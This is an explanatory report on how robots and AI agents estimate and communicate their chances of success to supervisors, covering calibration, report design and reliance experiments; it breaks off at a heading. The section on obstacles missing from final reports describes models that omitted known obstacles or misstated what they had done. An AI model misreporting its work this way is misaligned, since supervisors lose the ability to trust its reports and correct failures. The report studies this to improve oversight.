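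Estimates made after the task were accurate when the agent could look at its own records. Over 23 tasks, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07 with the session history available, and by a factor of 5.4 after the researchers removed timestamps and similar clues. Without those clues, Fable and Astra were typically off by a factor of about 2.6. The accurate estimates came from reading the records, which the supervisor's software could do without asking the agent.

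Cost and time are related, but an agent waiting for a slow program uses time without generating much text. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko describe a separate benchmark, BAGEN, that tests whether agents can estimate the resources they still need and warn when a task is unlikely to finish within its budget.

### Obstacles missing from the final report

After a task, an agent usually summarizes what it did, with or without estimating the probability that it succeeded. The summary can mislead even when the agent has all the relevant information. Suppose a supervisor asks for changes to a file that doesn't exist. If the agent creates a new one and reports that the work is complete, the supervisor may never learn that the original is missing.

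OpenAI found that two models it released in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, though they did about as well on most alignment tests (system card, OpenAI's account of its safety tests, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the one for everyday work. Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* reports that the omissions occurred in two tests, with a missing file as one example of an omitted obstacle, and that OpenAI found they were less common with extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent. Other software that uses the same models would need its own instructions.

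A related fault contributed to OpenAI's decision in September to shelve an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the model sometimes failed to accurately disclose what it had and hadn't done.

Calibration tests would not catch these omissions. An agent could give well-calibrated probabilities of success and still omit why a particular job went wrong, which the supervisor needs to know to fix it. A tester has to compare the summary with the record of the agent's actions. The easiest way is to create an obstacle, such as a missing file, and see whether the summary mentions it.

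### Which remedies help most

Researchers have measured the effects of most remedies for poor estimates, though on different models and tasks. In the table, the figures for the past success rate are for a supervisor who ignores the agent's estimate and always forecasts that model's success rate on such tasks. The baseline for the coding models is the ordinary estimate, made with the patch in view.

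| Remedy | Agent | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on outcomes | Qwen2.5-7B, first three steps | 0.229 → 0.137 | 0.69 → 0.76 |
| Instructions to look for bugs | GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.40 → 0.31 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Instructions to look for bugs | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 → 0.51 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
| Instructions to look for bugs | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.36 → 0.26 | 0.55 → 0.64 |
| Past success rate only | GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.40 → 0.23 | 0.58 → 0.50 |
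| Past success rate only | Gemini 3 Pro | 0.65 → 0.17 | 0.51 → 0.50 |
| Past success rate only | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.36 → 0.20 | 0.55 → 0.50 |

Using each model's past success rate as the forecast for every task gave a better Brier score than the bug-finding instructions for all three coding models. This doesn't require a long record, since estimating GPT-5.2-Codex's rate from only 20 past results would give an expected score of about 0.24. However, because the forecast is the same for every task, it can't help a supervisor choose between them.

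Telling a reviewer to look for bugs may help it distinguish failed repairs from successful ones, at least for some models. In one repair to a library catalogue, the ordinary reviewer gave a small, sensible-looking change an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to find faults gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still drop the new field, and the patch did fail. For Gemini and Claude, the bug-finding instructions lowered confidence more on failed repairs than on successful ones, though neither difference was statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they lowered confidence by about the same amount on both, and recalibration could do that more cheaply. The bug-finding review cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

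Kaddour and colleagues recalibrated GPT-5.2-Codex's ordinary estimates using Platt scaling, the two-number correction described in the section on testing, and cut its calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. They probably fitted and tested the correction on the same 100 tasks, because chance alone would typically produce an error of about 0.04 on 100 new ones. Recalibration still seems the best way to use a record of past results, since it corrects the average estimate and keeps any information in the estimates about which tasks are harder.

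Using a different model to review the work did not reliably improve predictions in a test of 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex had a better Brier score on Gemini's patches than Gemini did (0.37 against 0.59), but its AUROC was only 0.39, which is worse than guessing. Gemini had a worse Brier score on GPT's patches than GPT did (0.55 against 0.36) and the same AUROC. Both reviewers rated GPT's patches higher than Gemini's, which may be partly correct because GPT's repairs succeeded more often in the main experiment.

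Another kind of separate predictor uses the probabilities the model assigned to each word as it wrote. In Hathidara's recorded runs, before the model was trained on outcomes, its average uncertainty over its words predicted success with an AUROC of 0.741 on the household tasks and 0.667 on the text games. Its stated confidence reached 0.610 and 0.619, counting only the steps where it gave a number. Measuring word uncertainty takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the word probabilities, and further training can make it unreliable. After training on outcomes, the model became much more certain of its words in general, and the AUROC on the text games dropped to 0.399.

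Training on outcomes is the only remedy here that clearly beat a constant forecast on the Brier score, but the evidence comes from a small model doing simple tasks. Only people who can train the model can use this method. Most supervisors will have to rely on a record of past results, and will need to rebuild much of that record when the developer replaces the model.

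## What to tell the supervisor and in what form

If the robot sends only the number 0.66, the supervisor cannot tell whether it is a probability, which time limit it refers to, or what will happen to the supplies if the crossing goes badly. The robot's software has most of this information by the time it has calculated the number. A good self-report includes the parts that affect the supervisor's decision, in a form that a busy person will read correctly.

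### What a usable report contains

In Acharya and colleagues' system, the user asks a question, such as whether the ball in a pushing task will reach its target within 15 seconds. The program reports its forecast as "83% confidence in ball reaching target within 15 seconds". This sentence gives the outcome, the time limit and the probability, so the user can check afterwards whether the ball reached the target in time.

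"Confidence" is a poor word here because a reader could take it to mean how sure the program is of its own forecast. "Chance" would be clearer, and the researchers already use it in their other example, which gives a "4% chance" of the ball going too fast.

At the crossing, the supervisor needs more than these three items:

| Item | What it helps the supervisor decide |
|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | Whether the forecast is about the right job |
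| Time limit | Whether to ask again because someone needs the supplies sooner |
| Probability | Whether to send the robot, or which robot to send |
| What happens in the bad cases | Whether to keep a second vehicle ready |
| Conditions assumed | Whether to wait for better conditions |
| Evidence | How much weight to give the probability |
| What would change the forecast | What to scout now, and when to step in later |

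The list of conditions is most useful when the supervisor knows something missing from the robot's data. The robot may have no record of last night's rain, but if it lists firm ground as an assumption, a supervisor who heard the rain can spot the problem. Field (2019) quotes the manager of DARPA's competency programme, Jiangying Zhou, who wanted machines to state which conditions they do well in and which they have little experience of. A robot can make such a statement even when it has too little data for a reliable probability. But from that statement alone, the supervisor can't tell how much worse the robot does on wet ground.

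An agent should report the evidence behind its forecast, because a figure of 85% can come from 100 simulated rollouts, from a record of real missions, or from asking a language model for a number. A language-model agent should also report its past success rate on similar tasks next to its own estimate, since the past rate can be more accurate.

*When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment by Joslyn and LeClerc that counts against replacing the whole list with a recommendation to send the robot or keep it back. People who had to decide whether to salt roads made better decisions when they saw the probabilities than when someone told them the best choice. Kay and colleagues explain that the best choice on average sometimes means salting a road that doesn't freeze, and after a few such cases people may stop following the advice. A robot could still add a recommendation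 to its forecast, as long as the supervisor can see the reasons for it.

### Showing a spread of arrival times

When the time limit is fixed, one probability may be enough. A supervisor who can still move the limit, or who must decide when to have a second vehicle ready, needs to see the spread of arrival times. The simplest way to show it is a range, such as "between 24 and 36 minutes in 95% of runs" for the crossing, but the supervisor can't work out the chance of missing the 30-minute limit from that range.

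A quantile dot plot shows the distribution as a small number of dots, each worth an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, each is worth 5%. For the crossing, they fall like this:

| Arrival | Dots |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | ●●●●●●●●●●●● |
| 28 minutes | ●●●●● |
| 36 minutes | ●● |
| Never | ● |

The usual version stacks the dots above a time axis. The supervisor counts three of the 20 dots beyond the 30-minute limit, so the chance of missing it is 15%. If someone now needs the supplies within 25 minutes, eight dots fall beyond the new limit, so the chance of success is 60%.

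Kay and colleagues designed this plot for predicted bus arrivals on a phone screen. They first surveyed 172 users of OneBusAway, an app that predicts when buses will come. Riders used it to decide when to leave and whether they had time to do something else first. The missing information they most wanted was the chance that the status on the screen was correct.

In the experiment that followed, 541 people each saw four displays and estimated probabilities, such as the chance that a bus would arrive within 10 minutes. When the true chance was 50%, their estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with either 100 dots or a smooth probability curve, and 16 with a row of 50 thin stripes. People can recognise groups of up to about five objects without counting, which probably explains why fewer dots worked better. Participants were more confident in their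 estimates with 20 dots than with 100 (81 against 73 on a 100-point scale), but they found the smooth curve more attractive than the 20 dots (66 against 43).

A few riders wanted no information about uncertainty. Five feared that they would then be responsible for a wrong decision, whereas with a single predicted time they could blame the app. This objection is weaker at the crossing, because the supervisor is responsible either way.

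### From better estimates to better decisions

Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested whether such displays also improve decisions. Each of 408 participants used one type of display to make up to 40 decisions about when to go to a bus stop. They earned coins for time spent on an activity beforehand and at their destination, lost coins for time spent waiting, and could exchange their coins for a small cash bonus. After each decision they learned when the bus had come. The researchers scored each decision by its average payoff, as a share of the best possible.

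Participants who saw 50 dots ended up earning about 97% of the best possible payoff, compared with about 92% for those who saw only a single predicted time. Their decisions were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points instead of 7. Participants who saw a curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment did nearly as well. A similar curve would suit the crossing, because the supervisor could read off the chance of arriving within any time limit.

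Written forecasts gave mixed results. Some participants read a time and the chance that the bus would arrive then or later. When that chance was 60% or 99%, they did nearly as well as people shown 20 dots. When it was 85%, they did about as badly as people with no information about uncertainty. A robot can still report an 85% chance, because its supervisor's task is different. The participants had to choose a time, and the text gave the probability for only one. The supervisor already has a time limit, and the robot gives the probability for that limit.

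Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the text was too inflexible, because one probability level cannot suit every situation. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence against this. It calculates what a perfectly rational reader who knew how the experiment generated its bus times could earn with each display. That reader would lose only about 1% of the full forecast's value with the 85% text and 7% with the 99% text, yet real people did better with the 99% text. The problem therefore seems to be how people use an 85% chance. Fernandes and colleagues also suggest that readers may treat 85% and 99% as nearly the same.

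Wu and colleagues criticise the experiment for giving participants little reason to study the displays. By their figures, someone who ignored the display and always left after the same well-chosen number of minutes would earn 90% to 96% of the best payoff, depending on the scenario. The group shown a single predicted time earned about as much. The five-point gain from the dots was therefore worth little money, but it was a large part of the improvement still possible.

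They also point out that every bus forecast in the experiment had a different mean, so a perfectly rational reader could have worked out the whole distribution from the single predicted time. In principle, the dots added no information, so their advantage must have come from being easier to use.

Later work mostly supports dot plots. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) compared them with intervals, smooth curves and animations as people decided whether to pay for a new player on a fantasy sports team. According to Wu and colleagues, dot plots did relatively well for both estimating probabilities and making decisions, while the results for intervals and curves depended on the task. *MetaExplorer* (2023) also cites several experiments that favour dot plots over intervals.

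A robot may never finish its task, so its version of the bus design needs a dot for "never". The decision experiment did not test such a dot, because every bus in it eventually came. A 20-dot plot can also leave out rare disasters. Each dot stands for a 5% chance, so a 2% chance of losing the robot would get no dot, and the robot should report that risk in words.

### Verbal labels

A supervisor who watches several robots may prefer a word to a number or a picture. For its demonstrations with a human supervisor, *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five bands: "very bad confidence" below 0.25, "bad" from 0.25, "fair" from 0.4, "good" from 0.6 and "very good" from 0.75. (The paper prints the start of the "good" band as 6, evidently a slip for 0.6.)

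The bands are for the outcome assessment, which weighs minutes early against minutes late. At the crossing this is 0.66, or "good confidence". The chance of arriving on time is 0.85, which would be "very good" in the same bands. The gap can be much wider with other time limits:

| Time limit | Chance of arriving in time | Its label | Outcome assessment (0 to 1) | Its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
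| 25 minutes | 0.60 | Good | 0.14 | Very bad |
| 28 minutes | 0.85 | Very good | 0.50 | Fair |
| 30 minutes | 0.85 | Very good | 0.66 | Good |
| 40 minutes | 0.95 | Very good | 0.93 | Very good |

A supervisor who sees only the label cannot tell which number it came from. Even if the designers always use the outcome assessment, the label still depends on how they calculate it. The label changes from "good" to "fair" if they score a non-arrival as 90 minutes instead of 60, and to "very good" if they sort the outcomes into four ranks.

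Small changes in the rollouts can also change the label. If two of the 24-minute runs had bogged down instead, the value would have fallen just below 0.6 and the label would have dropped from "good" to "fair". The robot in the earlier example, which arrives late in half its runs, would also get the label "good".

People also disagree about what probability words mean. Fernandes and colleagues cite research from 1988 that found different people interpret the same expression differently, and research from 1999 that found the meaning of "likely" changes with context. If a robot reports "good confidence", one supervisor might therefore send it while another keeps it back.

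Adding cautious words to numbers seems to matter less. In *From Delays to Densities*, Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024) gave 109 people text forecasts of the night's lowest temperature, either plain or with words such as "might" and "could", and asked whether they would salt a road. They found no effect of the cautious wording on decisions, confidence or trust. Both versions included a most likely temperature and a range with a 50% chance, so the result doesn't show what happens when words replace numbers.

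If designers use labels, they should show the probability beside each one and tie each label to an action. For example, the event-triggered paper suggests that "fair" could prompt the supervisor to watch the robot more closely without taking control. Its demonstrations reported only "very bad" and "very good", so they did not test the middle of the scale.

### Asking the robot questions

In a dialogue, the supervisor can ask for details that would clutter a standard report. Frasca and colleagues demonstrated this with a small humanoid robot that performed a short dance. Before the dance, the instructor asked whether the robot knew how to do it, what the steps were and how likely it was to succeed. The robot listed the steps and gave a probability of 0.9. When the instructor paused the dance partway through, the robot correctly named the current, previous and next steps. After the dance, it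 reported an updated probability of 0.91667.

The five decimal places suggest far more precision than the robot's estimate had. A simple running average would rise from 0.9 to 0.91667 after one success if the 0.9 were given the weight of only five earlier attempts. "About 90%, from few attempts" would have been a better answer.

The system could not account for the surroundings, so it would have given the same 0.9 on a slippery floor. It also did not update the probability during a task, so if the instructor had asked during the pause, the calculation would still have included the completed steps. At the crossing, a robot with this system could correctly report which stretch it was on but give an out-of-date probability of arriving in time.

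A supervisor can also forget to ask about the worst case. At the crossing, someone who asked only for the chance of arriving within 30 minutes would not hear about the five runs in which the robot bogs down. It seems safer for the robot to open with a short standard report and then take questions. The robot also has to choose how much detail to give. Frasca and colleagues' robot names the main step it is working on but not the small movements within it, and they note that tasks lasting days or weeks will need a more flexible rule.

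In the road-salting experiment, Stokes and colleagues also tested spoken forecasts and pictures. People rated speech as more trustworthy than text or pictures, but they took more risks with it. Salting cost $1,000 and ice on an unsalted road cost $3,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing exceeded a third. With spoken forecasts, people were equally likely to salt or not when that chance was about one half. They could replay the recording, but in 72% of trials they listened only once. A robot that speaks its forecast should therefore also leave the numbers on a screen.

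### Before, during and after the crossing

The supervisor needs the full report before departure, when it is still easy to wait, scout the ground or choose another vehicle. During the crossing, most of it has not changed, and repeating it would bury the news. Ten minutes into the slow crossing, a useful update would be: "150 metres behind plan. Likely arrival after about 34 minutes. Chance of arriving within 30 minutes now 25%, down from 85%. A firmer route is still open." (The 25% comes from the records of similar slow runs in the section on revising forecasts.)

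An update should also include the time of the last observation. Experienced riders checked the age of the bus app's data before trusting a prediction. Kay and colleagues left the data's age out of their design because they thought the prediction itself should account for it. That is reasonable if the model does so, but a robot's outcome distribution often won't, and without the time a supervisor can't tell an old 85% forecast from a new one.

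After the crossing, the supervisor needs the actual result next to the forecast, and the cause of any difference. The report might read, "The robot arrived after 34 minutes, four minutes late. Before departure, it forecast an 85% chance of arriving in time. Its wheels slipped on low ground that the simulation treated as firm." The supervisor can then correct the map instead of replacing a wheel. Frasca and colleagues also want a robot to work out whether another method would have been better, such as pushing rocks aside instead of picking them up, but their demonstration only updated the probability. A language-model agent's final report should list every obstacle the agent met, including those it got around.

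### When an update deserves an interruption

The event-triggered system reports every new confidence value, even when it has barely changed. With frequent false alarms, a supervisor who had to read every report would soon start to ignore them. A better design would use surprise to trigger recalculation, but interrupt the supervisor only when the new forecast could change a decision.

The costs in the road-salting task show how to set that limit. If a precaution costs $C$ and prevents a loss of $L$, it is worth taking when the chance $p$ of the loss satisfies

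$$p>\frac{C}{L}.$$

For salting, this is $1{,}000/3{,}000$, or a third. Suppose the robot could still switch to a firmer route and arrive in time, and switching would cost a third as much as a late delivery. The chance of missing the limit was 15% before departure, so the original route was the better choice. It would still be better if the chance rose to 25%, and the robot could just update the screen. A rise to 75% would make switching the better choice, so the robot should interrupt the supervisor.

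The robot also has to interrupt the supervisor while it can still take the firmer route. New rollouts can take several minutes, and the robot might pass the turning before they finish. It should report at once that it is 150 metres behind and that the 85% forecast no longer holds, then send the new forecast when it is ready.

It can also be worth interrupting the supervisor when the robot's chances of success improve. If the supervisor has taken control or is holding a second vehicle in reserve, the news may free them for other work.

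### A bad report and a good one

Suppose the robot sends this before departure:

> Crossing: very good confidence (0.85). Expected arrival time: 28 minutes.

Both numbers are correct, and most supervisors would probably send the robot. Here is a better report from the same 100 rollouts:

> The robot has an 85% chance of delivering the supplies within 30 minutes of departure. It arrived in time in 85 of 100 simulated runs, mostly after 24 minutes. It took 36 minutes in ten runs, and in the other five it bogged down and never arrived. The simulation assumes firm ground, and the robot has no record of a real crossing after rain. Soft low ground would reduce the chance of success, so it would help to scout it first, if possible. The robot will send a new forecast if it has covered less than 380 metres after 10 minutes.

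The 380 metres is two standard deviations below the expected 500. Item by item, the reports compare as follows:

| Item | Bad report | Good report |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome predicted | "Crossing", which might not include the supplies | Delivery of the supplies |
| Time limit | Missing | 30 minutes from departure |
| Probability | 0.85, without saying of what | 85% chance of delivery within the limit |
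| Bad cases | Hidden in a mean that counts each non-arrival as 60 minutes | Ten runs six minutes late, five that never arrive |
| Conditions assumed | Missing | Firm ground |
| Evidence | Missing | 100 simulated runs, no real crossing after rain |
| What would change the forecast | Missing | Soft low ground, or slow progress after 10 minutes |

Only the second report gives a supervisor who knows about the rain a reason to scout the low ground. It takes longer to read, however, and neither the bus studies nor the road-salting experiment tested a report with all seven items. On a crowded screen, the robot could show the 85% and the five lost runs first and keep the rest one tap away. The five runs need to be on the first screen because a supervisor who sees only a high percentage may never open the rest.

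## How self-reports change what supervisors do

A forecast helps a supervisor only if it leads to better decisions. Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means using the agent when it will do well enough and not using it otherwise. Over-reliance means using it too readily, and under-reliance means not using it enough. Reliance differs from trust, which in most of the experiments below means how reliable or capable people rate the agent on a questionnaire. A supervisor can trust a robot highly and still be right not to use it on a wet morning, so a rise in trust doesn't show that self-reports are improving decisions.

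### What a wrong report costs

Suppose an on-time crossing is worth 10 points to the supervisor and a missed one costs 40. If the robot's chance of arriving in time is $p$, sending it is worth, on average,

$$10p-40(1-p)=50p-40.$$

The expected gain from sending the robot is positive only when $p$ is above 80%. A supervisor who receives a forecast of 85% should send it, and will gain an average of 2.5 points per mission if the forecast is right. If the true rate is 75%, the supervisor will instead lose an average of 2.5 points per mission. A supervisor who keeps the robot back because of a 75% forecast, when the true rate is 85%, also gives up an average of 2.5 points per mission but never finds out about the loss.

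An error has no effect on this decision if the forecast and the true chance are on the same side of the 80% limit. A forecast of 99% for a mission with a true chance of 89% is just as far off, but the supervisor is still right to send the robot.

The limit also depends on the alternative. If the supervisor could drive the robot by remote control, and expected this to be worth 4 points after accounting for the extra time, the robot should drive itself only if the forecast is above 88%, so the 85% forecast would be a reason to take control.

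Experiments usually measure reliance by whether people follow advice that turns out to be right or wrong. For cases where a person's initial answer differs from the AI's, *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong AI answers the person switches to, and under-reliance as the share of correct ones the person does not switch to. These measures suit quiz questions but can mislead when chance affects the outcome. If a robot's true chance of success is 85% and a supervisor sends it on 100 missions, about 15 will fail. Similar measures would count all 15 as over-reliance, even if sending the robot was the right decision each time.

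### Experiments with robot self-reports

The most detailed evidence on robots comes from Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. They recruited 155 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, to get a simulated robot across a grid. Driving into a crater ended the task, and debris could knock the robot off course when it drove itself. The map showed only the hazards near the robot and in areas it had already explored. At any time, participants could choose to drive the robot, let it drive itself, or abort.

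Every participant did some tasks without a report and some with a one-line report at the start, such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". For one group, the software calculated the report from 100 simulated runs, using the outcome assessment. For the other, it picked one of the five confidence labels at random. The researchers also gave some participants a robot that followed a good policy and others a robot that chose about half its moves at random.

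Participants started each task with 5 bonus points. They lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. If the robot's chance of success was $p$, letting it drive all the way earned $5p$ points on average. Aborting at once left 2 points, so using the robot was better than aborting whenever $p$ was above 40%. Driving 30 squares by hand also left 2 points. These incentives favoured the robot much more than those at the crossing, where the threshold is 80%.

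Participants failed significantly less often with calculated reports than with no report. The paper calls the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 (0 means no association and 1 is the maximum). However, its test statistic of 19.8 for 904 tasks implies $\sqrt{19.8/904}\approx0.15$, which is usually considered small. The robot's driving had a larger effect, at 0.35. The test for the reports' effect treats the tasks as independent, although each person did about eight, so the result is less certain than its *p*-value suggests.

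Aborts increased when the robot gave a report, so some of the avoided failures may have been tasks that people gave up on. The researchers also did not test whether failures were less common with calculated reports than with random ones, so some of the benefit may have come from people being more careful when they received any report.

To measure the choice of control, Conlon and colleagues compared the number of moves made by the robot and by the participant:

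$$\frac{a_{\text{robot}}-a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}}+a_{\text{participant}}}.$$

Participants took significantly more control after the robot reported "bad" or "very bad" confidence than after it reported "good" or "very good" confidence. They tended to follow the report whether or not it was accurate, so inaccurate self-assessments could mislead them. Even after reports of low confidence, they let the robot do some of the driving. The researchers suggest looking for a bias towards automation, but the 40% limit may partly explain why participants did this.

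The reports had little effect on stated trust. Participants rated the robot's capability and reliability slightly higher when it gave calculated reports, but neither difference was significant (*p* = 0.06 and 0.25), and both were about a tenth of a standard deviation or less. Good driving raised the ratings by a standard deviation or more. The questions were about performance, and the researchers suspect that participants rated how well the robot drove and ignored how well it judged itself.

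The abstract of a second paper, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed's *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), reports better performance, better-informed choices of control and increased trust. According to the project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, both papers describe the same study of 155 people, so the second is not a replication.

An earlier experiment, from Israelsen's 2019 doctoral research, used a simple version of the doughnut delivery. As Israelsen and colleagues describe it, 255 people recruited on Mechanical Turk looked at randomly generated road maps and decided whether to approve or cancel each delivery. They earned money for successful deliveries, lost a little for cancelling, and lost a lot for approving a delivery that ended in capture. Each group saw the truck's outcome assessment, its solver quality, both or neither.

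People who saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups. This supports reporting the two together, although the summary gives no effect size. They also reported slightly more trust in the truck. Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small increase as a sign that people's expectations matched the truck's abilities on a difficult task. That is possible, but trust would also change little if people hardly thought about the reports when answering the questionnaire.

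| Comparison | Task results | Choice of control | Stated trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: calculated report or none | Fewer failures, more aborts | Not tested | No significant change |
| Navigation: low or high reported confidence | Not tested | More driving by hand when confidence was low | Not tested |
| Navigation: good or erratic driving | Fewer failures with good driving | Not tested | Higher by 1.0 to 1.1 standard deviations |
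| Delivery: both reports or fewer | More deliveries completed | Approve or cancel only | Slightly higher |

### When the confidence is wrong

The random reports in the navigation study contained no information. A real robot's forecasts are more likely to be informative but somewhat too high or too low. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested confidence errors of ten percentage points, the same size as the error at the crossing. Their 126 participants guessed which of three cities a photo showed, saw an AI's answer and its confidence, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time for every participant, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

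| | Underconfident AI (60%) | Calibrated AI (70%) | Overconfident AI (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who noticed the error | 29% | No error | 26% |
| Gain in accuracy after seeing the AI's answers | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |

Most people who used a miscalibrated AI thought its confidence was about right. Compared with the group whose AI was calibrated, people with the overconfident AI adopted wrong answers more often, and people with the underconfident AI rejected correct answers more often, each by about one standard deviation. Stated trust did not differ significantly between the three groups, so a designer who relied on a trust questionnaire would have missed the problem.

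In a second experiment with another 126 people, Li and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, gave them feedback after each practice question, and summarized the AI's performance. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now noticed the miscalibration. People adopted fewer wrong answers from the overconfident AI, but they also rejected more correct ones, and their overall results did not improve significantly.

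One possible reason is that the word "overconfident" gives the direction of the error but not its size. If a robot's forecasts are always ten points too high, a forecast of 95% means 85%, and a forecast of 85% means 75%. The supervisor should still send the robot in the first case but not in the second. Someone who knows only that the robot is overconfident might hold it back both times. It would be safer for the software to correct the forecast before the supervisor sees it.

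Larger errors in stated confidence do more damage. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on half of them and labelled its advice as high, medium or low confidence. Seeing the advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when high confidence went with correct advice and low confidence with wrong advice, but by only 2 points when those labels were reversed.

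Most of the harm came from people ignoring correct advice. For people whose first answer was wrong, Fregosi and colleagues calculated an odds ratio for rejecting correct advice versus accepting it. The ratio was 0.54 when the labels were accurate and 6.29 when they were reversed. For people whose first answer was right, the equivalent ratio for accepting wrong advice rose from 0.14 to 0.46 when the labels were reversed, so most of them kept their answer even against confident advice. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain some of these results.

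There is also evidence that exaggerated confidence can help. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes experiments in which people answered two-option questions and could revise their answers after seeing an AI's advice. They did better when the researchers inflated the AI's confidence. Fregosi and colleagues attribute this to known limits in how people interpret probabilities. If people give good advice too little weight, exaggeration can compensate. At the crossing, however, inflating a 75% forecast to 85% would turn a correct decision to wait into a loss of 2.5 points.

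### Learning to correct a biased forecast

People can learn to correct for an AI's bias if they find out quickly whether it was right. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people judged whether an AI had correctly picked the more common colour of dot in an animation. The two colours were always equally common, so participants had only the AI's stated confidence to go by. They got feedback after each of 50 rounds.

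| AI's confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

In the reversed condition, where the AI was more likely to be right when its confidence was low, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with less than 15% in the other conditions.

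Li and Steyvers describe a person's interpretation of the confidence $c$ with two numbers, a baseline level of trust $b$ and a sensitivity $w$. The person then believes that the AI is right with probability $v$, where

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\log\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

After each round, the model moves $b$ and $w$ in the direction that would have reduced the error. This closely resembles the Platt scaling a tester would use, except that the person does it intuitively. On average, participants started with $b=0.60$ and $w=0.69$. Someone with those values would read a confidence of 85% as 86%, and 50% as 65%.

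This result seems to conflict with the photo experiment, where few people noticed overconfidence, but the task here was much easier. The confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. The distributions used in the overconfident condition imply that the AI was right about 96% of the time at 80% confidence and only 23% of the time at 70%, so participants only had to find the cut-off between 70% and 80%. It is much harder to discover that a robot succeeds on 75% of missions when it forecasts 85%, which takes a tester about 110 missions. Participants in the first photo experiment also had no feedback on each answer.

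Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested the role of feedback more directly. People answered 30 reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with a chatbot that argued for a particular answer. Each group's chatbot was consistently right, consistently wrong, or right half the time. With feedback after each conversation, people followed the consistently right chatbot 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, they followed the right one 38% of the time and the wrong one 48% of the time. This is indirect evidence about forecasts, because the chatbots did not state a probability, but it shows how badly people can judge an adviser when they never learn the answers.

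A supervisor gets less feedback than the participants in either experiment. Li and Steyvers' participants learned whether the AI was right even when they had judged that it was wrong, but a supervisor who cancels a mission never learns how it would have gone. Feedback also comes more slowly, since fifty rounds took their participants about nine minutes and fifty half-hour crossings would take 25 hours of driving.

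### After a run of correct reports

If the robot's first few forecasts prove right, the supervisor may stop checking later ones. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, which gave feedback, a chatbot that had been right four times in a row moved people's confidence towards a false answer by an average of 46 percentage points, compared with 23 points for a chatbot with a mixed record. These groups had only 24 and 21 people. Across true and false answers combined, the consistently right chatbot moved confidence significantly further than the mixed one, but did not win over significantly more people.

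However, reliance was usually high from the start and fell only when people saw the chatbot make mistakes. This means the risk with a new robot begins on its first mission.

A supervisor also learns little about a robot from four successes. A robot that arrives in time on 85% of crossings will succeed four times in a row 52% of the time, and one that arrives in time on 75% will do so 32% of the time. The supervisor should send the first robot and keep the second back, but can't easily tell them apart after four successful crossings.

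Jones and colleagues tested feedback after each decision as a countermeasure, and it made people rely less on a bad adviser. But this feedback can't warn people about the first failure of a robot that has succeeded so far. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) adds that feedback can also fail because people may not change their beliefs, may change them too little, or may change them without changing how much they rely on the AI. It suggests trying summaries of the AI's performance over time. For the robot, such a summary could list all its past forecasts of about 85% and show on how many of those missions it arrived in time.

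### After false alarms

A supervisor who has checked on the robot several times for nothing may start to ignore its warnings. None of the robot experiments above measured this. The nearest evidence comes from Li and colleagues' underconfident AI, which expressed too much doubt about answers that were usually right. Participants took that doubt too seriously and rejected more of its correct answers, so needless doubt can do harm even before people learn to ignore it.

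The study tried to counter this by telling people that the AI was underconfident. Although 76% then recognised the underconfidence, people still rejected too many correct answers, and they trusted the AI's accuracy less. Telling people about the underconfidence is therefore a poor substitute for correcting it.

Ignoring alarms can also be reasonable. At the crossing, only about 31% of alarms from the failure monitor FIPER would be correct with its designers' preferred settings. That is just below the one-in-three chance that would justify switching to a firmer route, so the supervisor would be right to stay on the original route after a typical alarm. But a supervisor who gets used to ignoring alarms may also ignore a much stronger warning, which is a good reason to send a probability with every alarm.

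### Stale reports

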